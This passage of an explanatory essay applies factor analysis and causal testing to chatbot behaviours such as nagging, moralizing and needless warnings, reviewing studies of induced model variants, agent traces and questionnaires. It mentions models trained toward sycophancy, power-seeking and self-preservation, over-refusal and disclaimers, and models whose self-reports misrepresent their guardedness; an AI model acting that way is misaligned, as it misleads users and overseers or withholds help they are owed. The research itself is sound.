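where Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ (psi) is a table with the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In words, the factors account for everything that two behaviors have in common, while each remainder adds only to the variance of its own behavior. This resembles Reichenbach's screening off: among rows with the same factor values, the behaviors no longer correlate.

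With a single factor, the score for behavior i is λᵢf + eᵢ. To find the correlation between two behaviors, multiply their scores and take the average. Every term that contains a remainder averages to zero, and f² averages to 1, which leaves

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ.

Suppose overprotectiveness has a loading of 0.8 on nagging, 0.6 on pathologizing, 0.5 on moralizing and 0.7 on a fourth behavior, needless warnings. The six correlations between these behaviors are then as follows.

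| | Nagging (1) | Pathologizing (2) | Moralizing (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologizing (2) | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | | |
| Moralizing (3) | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | |
| Needless warnings (4) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

The square of a behavior's loading on a factor is the share of the behavior's variance that the factor explains. Overprotectiveness explains 64% of the variance in nagging but only 25% in moralizing.

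Researchers have to work in the other direction, because they see the correlations and not the loadings. Three correlations are enough to recover the loading of nagging:

λ₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃ = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64,

so λ₁ = 0.8. (Changing the sign of every loading fits equally well and only turns the factor upside down.) Using needless warnings in place of moralizing gives (0.48 × 0.56) / 0.42, which is also 0.64. The two answers agree because one factor really did produce these correlations.

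This agreement is the basis of a test. Four behaviors can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

Psychologists call these tetrad products. They are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once. Suppose nagging and pathologizing have an extra connection, perhaps because a diagnosis leads the model to recommend rest. If this raises their correlation from 0.48 to 0.60, the first product becomes 0.21 while the others stay at 0.168, so one factor can no longer explain all six correlations.

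Testing for one factor behind nagging, pathologizing and moralizing requires measuring at least one more behavior that the same trait ought to affect. Three behaviors have three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings to adjust, so it nearly always fits perfectly. If each correlation were 0.30, for example, three loadings of about 0.55 would reproduce them, whatever their cause. With four behaviors, the model must fit six correlations with four loadings, so it can fail.

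Correlations among three measures can rule out a single factor only in extreme cases. For example, correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 would require a squared loading of 1.8, which is impossible because a squared loading is the share of a measure's variance that the factor explains. If all the loadings are positive, no correlation can be smaller than the product of the other two. Juan Manuel Contreras applied this rule in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* to models' own reports of how responsive they are, human ratings and judge models' ratings. The self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings, which correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, so a single factor would require a correlation of at least about 0.3 between the self-reports and the human ratings. The observed correlation was 0.18, but with only 25 models, the shortfall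 could have been due to chance.

The same problem affects tetrads. A correlation of 0.48 from 25 rows has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.74. The three products will therefore differ even when the one-factor model is true, and a real departure from that model may go unnoticed.

### Choosing, rotating and comparing factors

With more than a handful of behaviors, researchers first decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation table. The first eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. The second is the variance of the combination that captures the most variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are about 2.27, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43. They add up to 4 because each of the four behaviors contributes one unit of variance.

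If the four behaviors were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 with unlimited data, but in a small sample the largest would exceed 1 by chance. Parallel analysis estimates by how much. A computer generates hundreds of tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real data, and calculates their eigenvalues. Researchers keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the largest eigenvalues from the random tables. They then compare the second factor's eigenvalue with the second-largest random ones, and so on, stopping at the first factor that fails.

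Parallel analysis doesn't always determine how many factors to keep. When Contreras analyzed 240 questionnaire items, it suggested 19 factors. He attributed the excess to small factors that reflected how the questions were asked, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and kept five.

Once there are two or more factors, the correlations no longer determine the loadings. Suppose nagging has loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two factors, and moralizing has loadings of 0.6 and −0.4. The first factor looks like a general overbearingness, and the second like a contrast between fussing and preaching. The correlation between the behaviors is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about 0.71 and 0.14 for nagging and 0.14 and 0.71 for moralizing. The correlation is still 0.20, but each behavior now has a factor almost to itself. In symbols, a rotation T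 satisfies TT′ = I, so

(ΛT)(ΛT)′ = ΛTT′Λ′ = ΛΛ′.

A popular method called varimax chooses the rotation that makes the squared loadings within each factor as unequal as possible. Each factor then tends to have a few large loadings and many small ones, which makes it easier to name. But varimax also tends to break up a general factor, which is what someone who suspects one trait behind many habits hopes to find. If a varimax solution puts nagging and moralizing on different factors, another rotation of the same data may still show a factor that affects both. Other methods allow the factors to correlate, which at least leaves the connection visible.

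To check whether a factor found in one model reappears in another, researchers compare the two lists of loadings, a and b, with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

The congruence coefficient is 1 when the loadings have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean that the factors are similar, and values of 0.95 or more mean that they are the same. The coefficient can be high even when the factors differ noticeably. If the loadings in the worked example were 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in a second model, the congruence would be 0.88, which counts as similar even though needless warnings barely load on the second model's factor.

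### Three factors in induced variants

Hunter and colleagues applied these methods separately to variants of each of three models: the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Each row is a run that shifted the intended trait through a system prompt, worked examples, fine-tuning or reward. Some rows are fine-tuned copies with a trait lowered instead of raised. Each model had between 73 and 89 rows. They left out five of their 24 traits, such as certainty and taste in aesthetics, because these have no close counterpart in theories of personality. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but they kept three for all. These are the average loadings after a varimax rotation.

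| Factor | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| Care | agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Principle | honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

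The short names are for convenience; Hunter and colleagues label each factor by its top three traits. The factors account for about half of the variance, and the rest is specific to single traits or is noise. Two traits, self-preservation and utilitarian ethics, have no loading as large as 0.40 on any factor.

Sycophancy varies with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness and caring about the user, as one might expect, so the names of behaviors are a poor guide to which ones vary together. Multiplying the loadings of sycophancy and narcissism on the first factor gives an implied correlation of about 0.63 from that factor alone. Perhaps a model that gushes about the user's ideas also describes itself in the same inflated style.

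This matters for nagging, pathologizing and moralizing, because none of them is among the 19 traits. The nearest traits are probably caring about the user, punitiveness and rule-based ethics. If nagging is mostly a form of care and moralizing a form of punishment, they would be at opposite ends of the second factor, and an increase in one would tend to come with a decrease in the other. But this is a guess based on the traits' names, and such guesses can be wrong, as the sycophancy result shows.

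Before the analysis, Hunter and colleagues centered each method's rows by subtracting the method's average change in every trait. Fine-tuning tends to make Qwen3.5-9B care less about the user and claim sentience more readily, whatever trait the training targets. If system prompts do this less, a table containing both kinds of row will show a negative correlation between the two traits because the fine-tuned rows are low on one and high on the other. Centering removes this difference between the methods, but it would also remove the effect of a real common cause that acted equally in every fine-tuning run, such as the weakening of one disposition that affects several behaviors. It doesn't remove differences in strength between runs of the same method, so a strong run may still change many traits at once and make them correlate.

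The three factors replicate well across the three models. Each model's factors have a congruence of at least 0.92 with those of the other two, whereas 95% of congruences were below 0.58 when each trait's scores were shuffled. This rules out chance, but the three models are not independent tests. Hunter and colleagues used the same trait definitions for all three and fine-tuned them on the same written demonstrations. If the demonstrations of narcissism also show a taste for risk, every model will learn both. The agreement may therefore come as much from the shared material as from any structure the models have in common.

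The variation that researchers create also may not match the variation that users meet. If a coach assigns athletes to either weightlifting or marathon running, the strongest will tend to have the least stamina, while in the general population fit people tend to have more of both. Nearly every row in this study exists because researchers tried to shift one of 24 chosen traits, several of which concern self-importance or power. If the list had instead included ten kinds of fussing, the first factor might well have been fussing. The differences between two releases of Claude come from changes to data, rewards and instructions that nobody selected to represent these traits.

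Still, induced variants have an important advantage over a collection of different models. They all start from the same model, so the factors describe what changes together when someone alters that model. This variation is more relevant to a claim about one model's habits, provided the alterations resemble what its developer might have done.

The mix of methods also affects the result. With only the fine-tuned copies that have a raised trait (14 to 18 per model), parallel analysis supports one or two factors. This is a weak test because there are fewer copies than traits, but it means the evidence for the third factor depends on combining fine-tuning with prompts, examples and rewards.

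In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues also looked for the factors inside the model. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one for each trait, and measured how training shifted the activations on 50 neutral prompts. Part of the shift was common to all the copies. After removing that part, they found that traits with opposite loadings in the behavioral analysis were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs of traits. Of the six behavioral factors in that version, only empathy appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. These results suggest that a factor in a model's outputs may have no single counterpart inside it, but they aren't decisive because they come from one small model and an older set of tests.

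### Features built from the same counts

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used whole models as the rows of their data and derived the traits from the models' behavior. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools. The researchers collected 345,667 records of agents at work from 21 public benchmarks and sampled 27,803 of them, covering 80 models. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labeled short quotations from every step with one of ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning or executing.

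They calculated 211 action features from these labels and 107 language features with a word-counting program. They subtracted the estimated effects of the task and of the software that runs the agent. Then they kept the features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different enough between models, which left 31 action features and 48 language features.

Separate factor analyses gave two factors for actions (planful and deliberate) and four for language (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). The action factors explain 78% of the variance in their features and the language factors 71%, compared with the half that Hunter and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored as the most planful models and GPT-5.1 as the least.

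Much of the difference may come from how the features are constructed. Ten of the 31 action features measure how often a model plans. One is planning's share of all labels, three are its shares in the early, middle and late parts of a run, and six are the probabilities that planning follows another action or a previous bout of planning. If one model plans in 60% of its steps and another in 20%, both at random, planning will follow every type of action 60% of the time in the first model and 20% in the second. All six probabilities will correlate perfectly across such models, even though none of the models is more likely to plan after one action than after another. The ten planning features all load most heavily on the planful factor. Another nine features measure how often a model reasons, and eight of them load most heavily on the deliberate factor.

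Other correlations are built into the measures. The shares of the ten kinds of action must add up to 1, so a model that plans more has to do less of something else. Among the language measures, the program counts pronouns as function words, so the two counts will tend to rise together.

Zhao and colleagues checked the stability of their factors by repeating the whole analysis with each of 12 task types left out in turn. Congruence never fell below 0.97 for either action factor. But correlations that follow from arithmetic would replicate too, so this check can't distinguish them from real ones. A better check would be to shuffle the order of the steps in every record and recalculate the features. Shuffling preserves the amount of planning but removes any tendency to plan at particular moments. If the loadings stayed roughly the same, the planful factor would be little more than the amount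 of planning measured in ten ways.

Even then, the factor would fairly measure a consistent difference between models in how often the judge detects planning. The judge's labels agreed only modestly with a person's (pooled kappa of 0.30 on 56 steps). We can't conclude from the 78% that many different behaviors share a source.

The same mistake would be easy to make with nagging. The number of nagging sentences, the share of replies that nag and the share that end with a nag would all load on one factor, and adding two weak measures of moralizing would barely change that factor. Using one score per behavior, with each score taken from different replies, is safer. A variant's nagging score could come from one set of prompts and its moralizing score from another, so that no single sentence or unusually long reply can contribute to both. This is possible only when the rows are models or variants,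 not single replies.

### Questionnaires made for people

Asking a model about itself takes much less work than collecting samples of its behavior. Many researchers have therefore given language models personality questionnaires, most often ones for the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In human samples, the answers form about five factors, with the questions on each trait loading mainly on their own factor. If language models' answers don't form the same factors, a model's extraversion score may not measure extraversion.

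Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-question Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 100 personas as the rows of the data. None of the models reproduced the five-factor pattern. On a second questionnaire, the models tended to answer "agree" to opposite statements, such as that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Without personas or some other source of variety, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis.

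Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used repeated answers from three GPT models as rows, about 400 per model, and compared them with answers from 365 people. On a questionnaire for six personality traits, people's answers fitted the expected factors only moderately well. GPT-3.5's answers led to impossible estimates, with correlations above 1, and the calculation for GPT-4 never reached a solution. In both models, one of the factors that did emerge consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded questions. GPT-4 Turbo answered some questions identically every time, which ruled out the analysis.

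These models are old, and the choice of rows makes the second result hard to interpret. If a model has a fixed level of agreeableness, that level stays constant across its repeated answers, so no agreeableness factor can appear in them, just as measuring one person's height 400 times will not reveal why tall people weigh more. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if a model resembles a population more than an individual. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects instead that questionnaires often fail to keep their factor structure even between groups of people, so a failure in language models reveals little about the models. That is a reason not to conclude that models lack personality, but it doesn't make their scores easier to interpret.

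Contreras wrote questions about things that language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, instead of human traits, and put them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors' congruence between the first and second halves of the runs was at least 0.957. They were real patterns in what the models wrote about themselves, but the factor scores hardly predicted how the models treated users. The scores' average correlation with human ratings of the models' replies was 0.09, although people and judge models agreed with each other at 0.51. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Only verbosity had a noticeably higher correlation, at 0.40, and even that could have been chance.

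Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior as its settings change. For each of 11 models, the rows of data were about 54 combinations of settings, such as the wording of the system prompt and the amount of randomness. Four tasks measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Big Five scores did not reliably predict behavior in these tasks. Only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, and two of those were opposite to the expected direction.

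A model's answers to questions about the specific task correlated more strongly with its behavior. When the model answered them in the same conversation, just before the task, the average correlation was 0.40, excluding implicit bias, where the relationship was reversed. Results varied widely between models. The average over all four tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a pooled figure would not describe either model.

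Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. For sycophancy, the correlation between the models' answers and their behavior fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The answers were fairly consistent across conversations, but the sycophantic behavior was not, with a correlation of −0.02. The original correlation apparently arose because the answers were still in the conversation and influenced what the model did next. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, which fits better with a lasting influence on both answers and behavior.

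## Why one factor does not prove one cause

Even a correlation that lasts from one conversation to the next can arise in several ways. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires designed for people. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between the models' scores. This result alone does not show that the models differ mainly in one underlying trait, because factor analysis uses only correlations, and very different causal structures can produce the same correlations.

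### A chain that looks like a trait

Suppose a model has no overprotective disposition, but each habit tends to set off the next. When it calls something a symptom, it usually goes on to recommend rest. Once it has told the user what to do, it often adds that they owe it to their friends. Pathologizing (A) causes nagging (B), and nagging causes moralizing (C):

A → B → C.

Let the first two behaviors correlate at 0.6 and the last two at 0.5. Pathologizing and moralizing then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because they are connected only through nagging. The formula for recovering loadings from three correlations gives

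- pathologizing: (0.6 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.36, so the loading is 0.6
- nagging: (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.3 = 1, so the loading is 1
- moralizing: (0.5 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.25, so the loading is 0.5.

With these loadings, a one-factor model reproduces all three correlations exactly even though there is no hidden trait, because the factor is nagging itself.

A loading of exactly 1 can suggest a chain, but measurement noise lowers the loading. If the nagging score has a reliability of 0.8, its two correlations fall to about 0.54 and 0.45, while the correlation between the other two behaviors stays at 0.3. The estimated loading of nagging is then 0.89, which looks like an ordinary strong loading on a trait.

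Measuring a fourth behavior reveals some causal chains. If moralizing led in turn to needless warnings, with a correlation of 0.6, the three tetrad products would be 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, so one factor could not explain the data. But if nagging led directly to each of the other three behaviors, the three products would be equal and the one-factor model would again fit. Training away the nagging would then also reduce the other three behaviors, which would not happen if a separate trait caused all four.

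### Thomson's dice

The dispute over what a factor means began with intelligence tests. Charles Spearman argued that pupils' scores correlate because all the tests draw on one general ability. As evidence, he cited correlation tables in which any two columns are proportional, which is equivalent to equal tetrad products.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced almost such a table with dice. Each of ten imaginary tests had its own set of dice, and the score was their total. Some dice counted toward several tests. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. One test with 20 dice and another with 21 had 5 in common, for example, so their correlation was

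5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

Of the 145 dice, 109 belonged to a single test and 36 to between two and five tests, so none affected all ten. Thomson and some students threw the whole set 36 times to simulate testing a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion was an average correlation between columns of about 1, after a correction for error. The dice gave 1.04. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils even to begin to distinguish this arrangement from a real general factor.

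Spearman replied with remarks about prearranged cards and coins. Thomson agreed that the arrangement of the dice was not random, but answered that many other arrangements would also pass. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not settle whether general ability is real. The argument went on for decades. *A gaggle of g's* describes it as more a "fusillade" from Thomson's side than a debate. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) took up Thomson's idea again almost a century after he proposed it.

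Suppose a language model has learned three unrelated habits from different parts of its training: bringing up health, giving orders, and guessing what lies behind a remark. Nagging combines health talk with orders, pathologizing combines health talk with guessing, and moralizing combines orders with guessing. If the habits vary independently and by the same amount across fine-tuned copies of the model, each pair of behaviors shares one of its two habits and correlates at 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.50. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 fits these correlations exactly, even though no habit affects all three behaviors. Adding a fourth behavior may not reveal this. With six habits, one shared by each pair of behaviors, all the correlations would be 0.33 and all the tetrad products would be equal, so one factor would still fit.

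### Behaviors that strengthen one another

Abilities could also correlate because they help one another grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, give the example of memory and strategy: a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and these make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, a term that biologists use for species that benefit each other, and they adapt an equation from ecology to describe it:

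dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is the speed at which it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

In words, each ability settles at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

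Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on these abilities varied independently, so there was no general ability, but each ability helped the others grow with equal strength (every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05). The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well, with high loadings for every ability. Without the mutual help, the correlations were close to zero. Two simulated people could do equally well overall for different reasons, one because of a high limit on memory and the other because of a high limit on language. When all the interactions are equally strong, as in this simulation, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so a larger sample would not help distinguish them.

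Something like this could happen in a language model during training, if learning to nag made moralizing easier to learn and vice versa. It could also happen during a conversation, because each remark stays in the context and may make others more likely. If each of the three behaviors settles at its own baseline plus 0.2 times the level of each of the other two, they correlate at 0.50, as they did with the overlapping habits.

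In simulations of mutualism, abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they develop, so the theory predicts that a general factor will strengthen over time. Testers could check this by comparing a model's first replies with its twentieth, or copies saved early in training with copies saved late. Evidence from people gives the prediction little support. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) measured the strength of the general factor across ages in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of that rise may have come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. The paper warns of important limitations, so its results count against mutualism but do not refute it.

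Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues (2010) offer a similar explanation of mental disorders in *Comorbidity*. They object to the assumption that depression is a hidden variable that separately causes insomnia and fatigue. People who don't sleep get tired, so the insomnia probably causes the fatigue. On this view, the symptoms form a causal network and are parts of the disorder rather than measures of it. Some symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, belong to both depression and anxiety, which could explain why the two often occur together.

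Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, points out that closely connected symptoms tend to load on the same factor. Borsboom also argues that a strongly connected network can stay active after its trigger is gone, an effect called hysteresis. Post-traumatic stress, for example, lasts long after the traumatic event.

The loop in which a nagged user answers curtly, and the model treats the curtness as another symptom, would be a network of this kind. A tester can change the earlier conversation, whereas a psychiatrist can't change a patient's history. Suppose a user mentions losing sleep and the model nags for the next ten replies. The tester makes two copies of the conversation. In the first, the tester deletes the remark about sleep but keeps the nagging replies. In the second, the tester keeps the remark but replaces the nagging replies with plain answers. If the model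 goes on nagging only in the first copy, its own earlier replies are sustaining the behavior.

Even that result would not rule out a latent trait. Nagging in its earlier replies could lead the model to portray a more overprotective character, and that character might then nag, diagnose and preach. The earlier replies would then be affecting later ones through the trait of overprotectiveness.

### Replies in defense of latent variables

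In a commentary published alongside Cramer and colleagues' paper, David Danks, Stephen Fancsali, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines called its picture of latent variable models a straw man, because a model can easily contain both a hidden common cause and direct effects between symptoms. They also reanalyzed the paper's data with algorithms that search for causal structure. Trouble sleeping, poor concentration, fatigue and irritability, all symptoms of anxiety, appeared to share an unobserved cause. Cramer and colleagues had used two of these, trouble sleeping and fatigue, to illustrate a direct link. However, the data were missing more than 70% of the possible values, and the commentators described their analysis as incomplete.

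In another commentary, Catherine Belzung and three co-authors defended latent variables on practical grounds. We say that a match caused a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen, because the match is what we could have done something about. Similarly, a latent variable may be worth looking for because acting on it would relieve all the symptoms at once. A developer would want to find an overprotectiveness variable in a chatbot for much the same reason.

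*Don't blame the model* (2018) argues that there is no clear boundary between network models and common-cause models, and that the contrast between static and dynamic models matters more. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that network theorists often justify their causal links by saying the links make sense. Critics can fairly reply that intuition is unreliable. A plausible link, such as a model nagging a user because it has diagnosed them, still needs evidence.

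Van der Maas and colleagues summarize three specific objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few of the small causes. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while some closely related ones correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, although damage to widely shared causes should impair many.

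The second objection could apply to language models too. If overlapping habits explain the correlations, behaviors that obviously share habits should correlate most. Yet in the induced variants that Hunter and colleagues studied, sycophancy loaded on the same factor as narcissism and power-seeking rather than agreeableness. These traits may share a less obvious habit, but the explanation is hard to test if we can always posit a hidden one.

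### The proportional-shift test

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that predict the same correlations. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) describes two readings of a factor model. The basic reading describes only how the measures correlate. The structural reading adds that other things affect the measures only through the factor, and that the measures have no effects on anything else. Researchers often show that the data fit the basic reading and then assume the structural one.

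The structural reading has a consequence that researchers can check without observing the factor. In the factor model, each score is λᵢf + eᵢ, the loading times the factor plus a remainder. Suppose some outside influence changes the average value of f by an amount d and leaves the remainders alone. The average score for behavior i then changes by λᵢd, so

shift in behavior i / loading of behavior i = d

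for every behavior. In the table, two different instructions both raise nagging by 0.40 standard deviations.

| | Nagging | Pathologizing | Moralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift from first instruction | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Shift ÷ loading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shift from second instruction | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift ÷ loading | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first instruction passes because changing one trait by half a standard deviation would explain all three shifts. The second fails because no change in that trait could increase nagging without also changing the other two behaviors.

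VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a popular life satisfaction questionnaire, in which people rate five statements about their lives. A single factor explains much of the variation in the answers. If life satisfaction as a whole affects survival, or is merely associated with it, each answer should differ between survivors and people who later died in proportion to its loading. Four of the statements were associated with lower mortality over the next four years, with risk ratios from 0.72 to 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98. The test rejected the structural reading in data from 12,135 people (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the questionnaire useful as a summary, but not as a measure of one thing with uniform effects.

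The test can also distinguish between the structures described earlier. In each structure in the next table, the three behaviors have correlations of 0.50 and loadings of 0.71. The last three columns show how much each behavior changes, in its own standard deviations, when a researcher raises one underlying source by one standard deviation.

| Structure | Source raised | Nagging | Pathologizing | Moralizing |
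|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | Overprotectiveness | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Overlapping habits | Talk about health | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mutual reinforcement | Nagging's own level | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Because the loadings are equal, only the first row passes. The chain in which pathologizing causes nagging and nagging causes moralizing also fails. Raising nagging by one standard deviation would raise moralizing by 0.5 and leave pathologizing unchanged. Dividing these changes by the loadings gives 1 for nagging, 1 for moralizing and 0 for pathologizing, which are not all equal.

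Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. An instruction to write longer replies might strengthen all three overlapping habits equally, and the shifts would then be proportional even though no trait exists. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt accept that no number of passes can prove the structural reading, but they count repeated passes with many different influences as evidence for it.

### What the test assumes

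The test assumes that the remainders are unrelated to the trait and that each score rises linearly with the trait. Floor effects make that relationship nonlinear. Estimating the loadings requires at least three behaviors, and the usual method also requires that the remainders be unrelated to one another. The loadings and shifts must be in the same units, so loadings from a comparison of fine-tuned copies may not suit shifts measured across single conversations.

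*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models, avoids factor analysis on the grounds that language models do not meet its assumptions. A second version of the test by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use the loadings. It needs only two behaviors but at least three conditions, such as a baseline and two influences. The influences pass if they shift the behaviors in the same proportions, for example by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 under one and 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10 under the other. However, two influences that each raise only nagging would also pass, since their shifts are proportional.

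The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the influence acts only through the trait. An instruction never to mention bedtime would reduce only the nagging, even in a model with a strong overprotective trait. Strictly, the structural reading is then false, because something other than the factor has affected nagging. But overprotectiveness could still be a common cause of all three behaviors. Since a developer can write an instruction against almost any single behavior, the structural reading is probably false for every chatbot.

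Testers should therefore use influences that aren't aimed at a particular behavior. A system prompt could describe the users as fragile, or as experts who dislike interference, without mentioning advice, diagnosis or ethics. They should also choose the influences before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who believes in the trait can dismiss each failure by saying the influence must have acted directly on one behavior.

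Language models suit this test better than people do because researchers can start every run from the same parameters and assign the conditions at random. Nobody can copy a person and give the copies different upbringings, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt had to work with records of deaths and exercise. Researchers can also influence a language model in three ways, by changing its prompt, its activations or its training. Each way has its own side effects. Fine-tuning, for example, causes drift, the change that almost any fine-tuning produces, so researchers need to compare its effects with those of fine-tuning on neutral text. If all three ways shift the behaviors in the same proportions, side effects are an unlikely explanation.

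*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that researchers can disable components inside models whose parameters are public, but have to rely on behavior for closed models. Outsiders therefore have to test a closed model such as Claude mainly by changing the prompt.

The test also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 independent replies in each condition, the margin of error for a shift is about ±0.09 standard deviations. Dividing the shift by a loading of 0.5 doubles the margin to about ±0.18, so an estimate of 0.50 could easily come from a true value of 0.35. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of replies to different prompts.

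### Whether a factor carries over to other models

Loadings estimated in one group of models may be wrong for another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains this problem in terms of measurement invariance, which holds when the items of a test measure the same thing in different groups. To define it, we need the scores on their original scale, with a baseline τᵢ (tau), the average score when the trait is at zero:

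xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢf + eᵢ.

Invariance comes in degrees. Configural invariance means that the same behaviors load on the same factor in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal baselines as well.

Suppose one family of models has loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for nagging, pathologizing and moralizing. A second family has been trained to stop as soon as the task is done, which leaves little room for nagging and lowers that loading to 0.2. The other two loadings are the same. A prompt that raises overprotectiveness by half a standard deviation will shift the second family's behaviors by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25. Dividing these shifts by the second family's own loadings gives 0.5 for all three behaviors, so they pass the test. Dividing them by the first family's loadings gives about 0.13, 0.50 and 0.50, and a tester would wrongly reject the common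 cause.

Unequal baselines cause a different mistake. If a third developer had taught its models to end every reply with a reminder to take breaks, those models would score higher on nagging than other models that were equally overprotective. Someone who compared only the average scores would wrongly conclude that these models were more overprotective.

Evidence from questionnaires suggests that invariance between people and language models often fails badly. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so the correlations between their scores on normally worded and reverse-worded questions were between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared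 with 9% to 16% in people's. A habit of agreeing with everything could therefore produce a large factor across models that doesn't measure the traits named in the questionnaires.

A questionnaire can look sound even when its expected factor structure does not hold. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models. The questions on each trait correlated well with one another, which researchers often take as a sign of quality, but the expected five-factor model fitted far too poorly to be acceptable.

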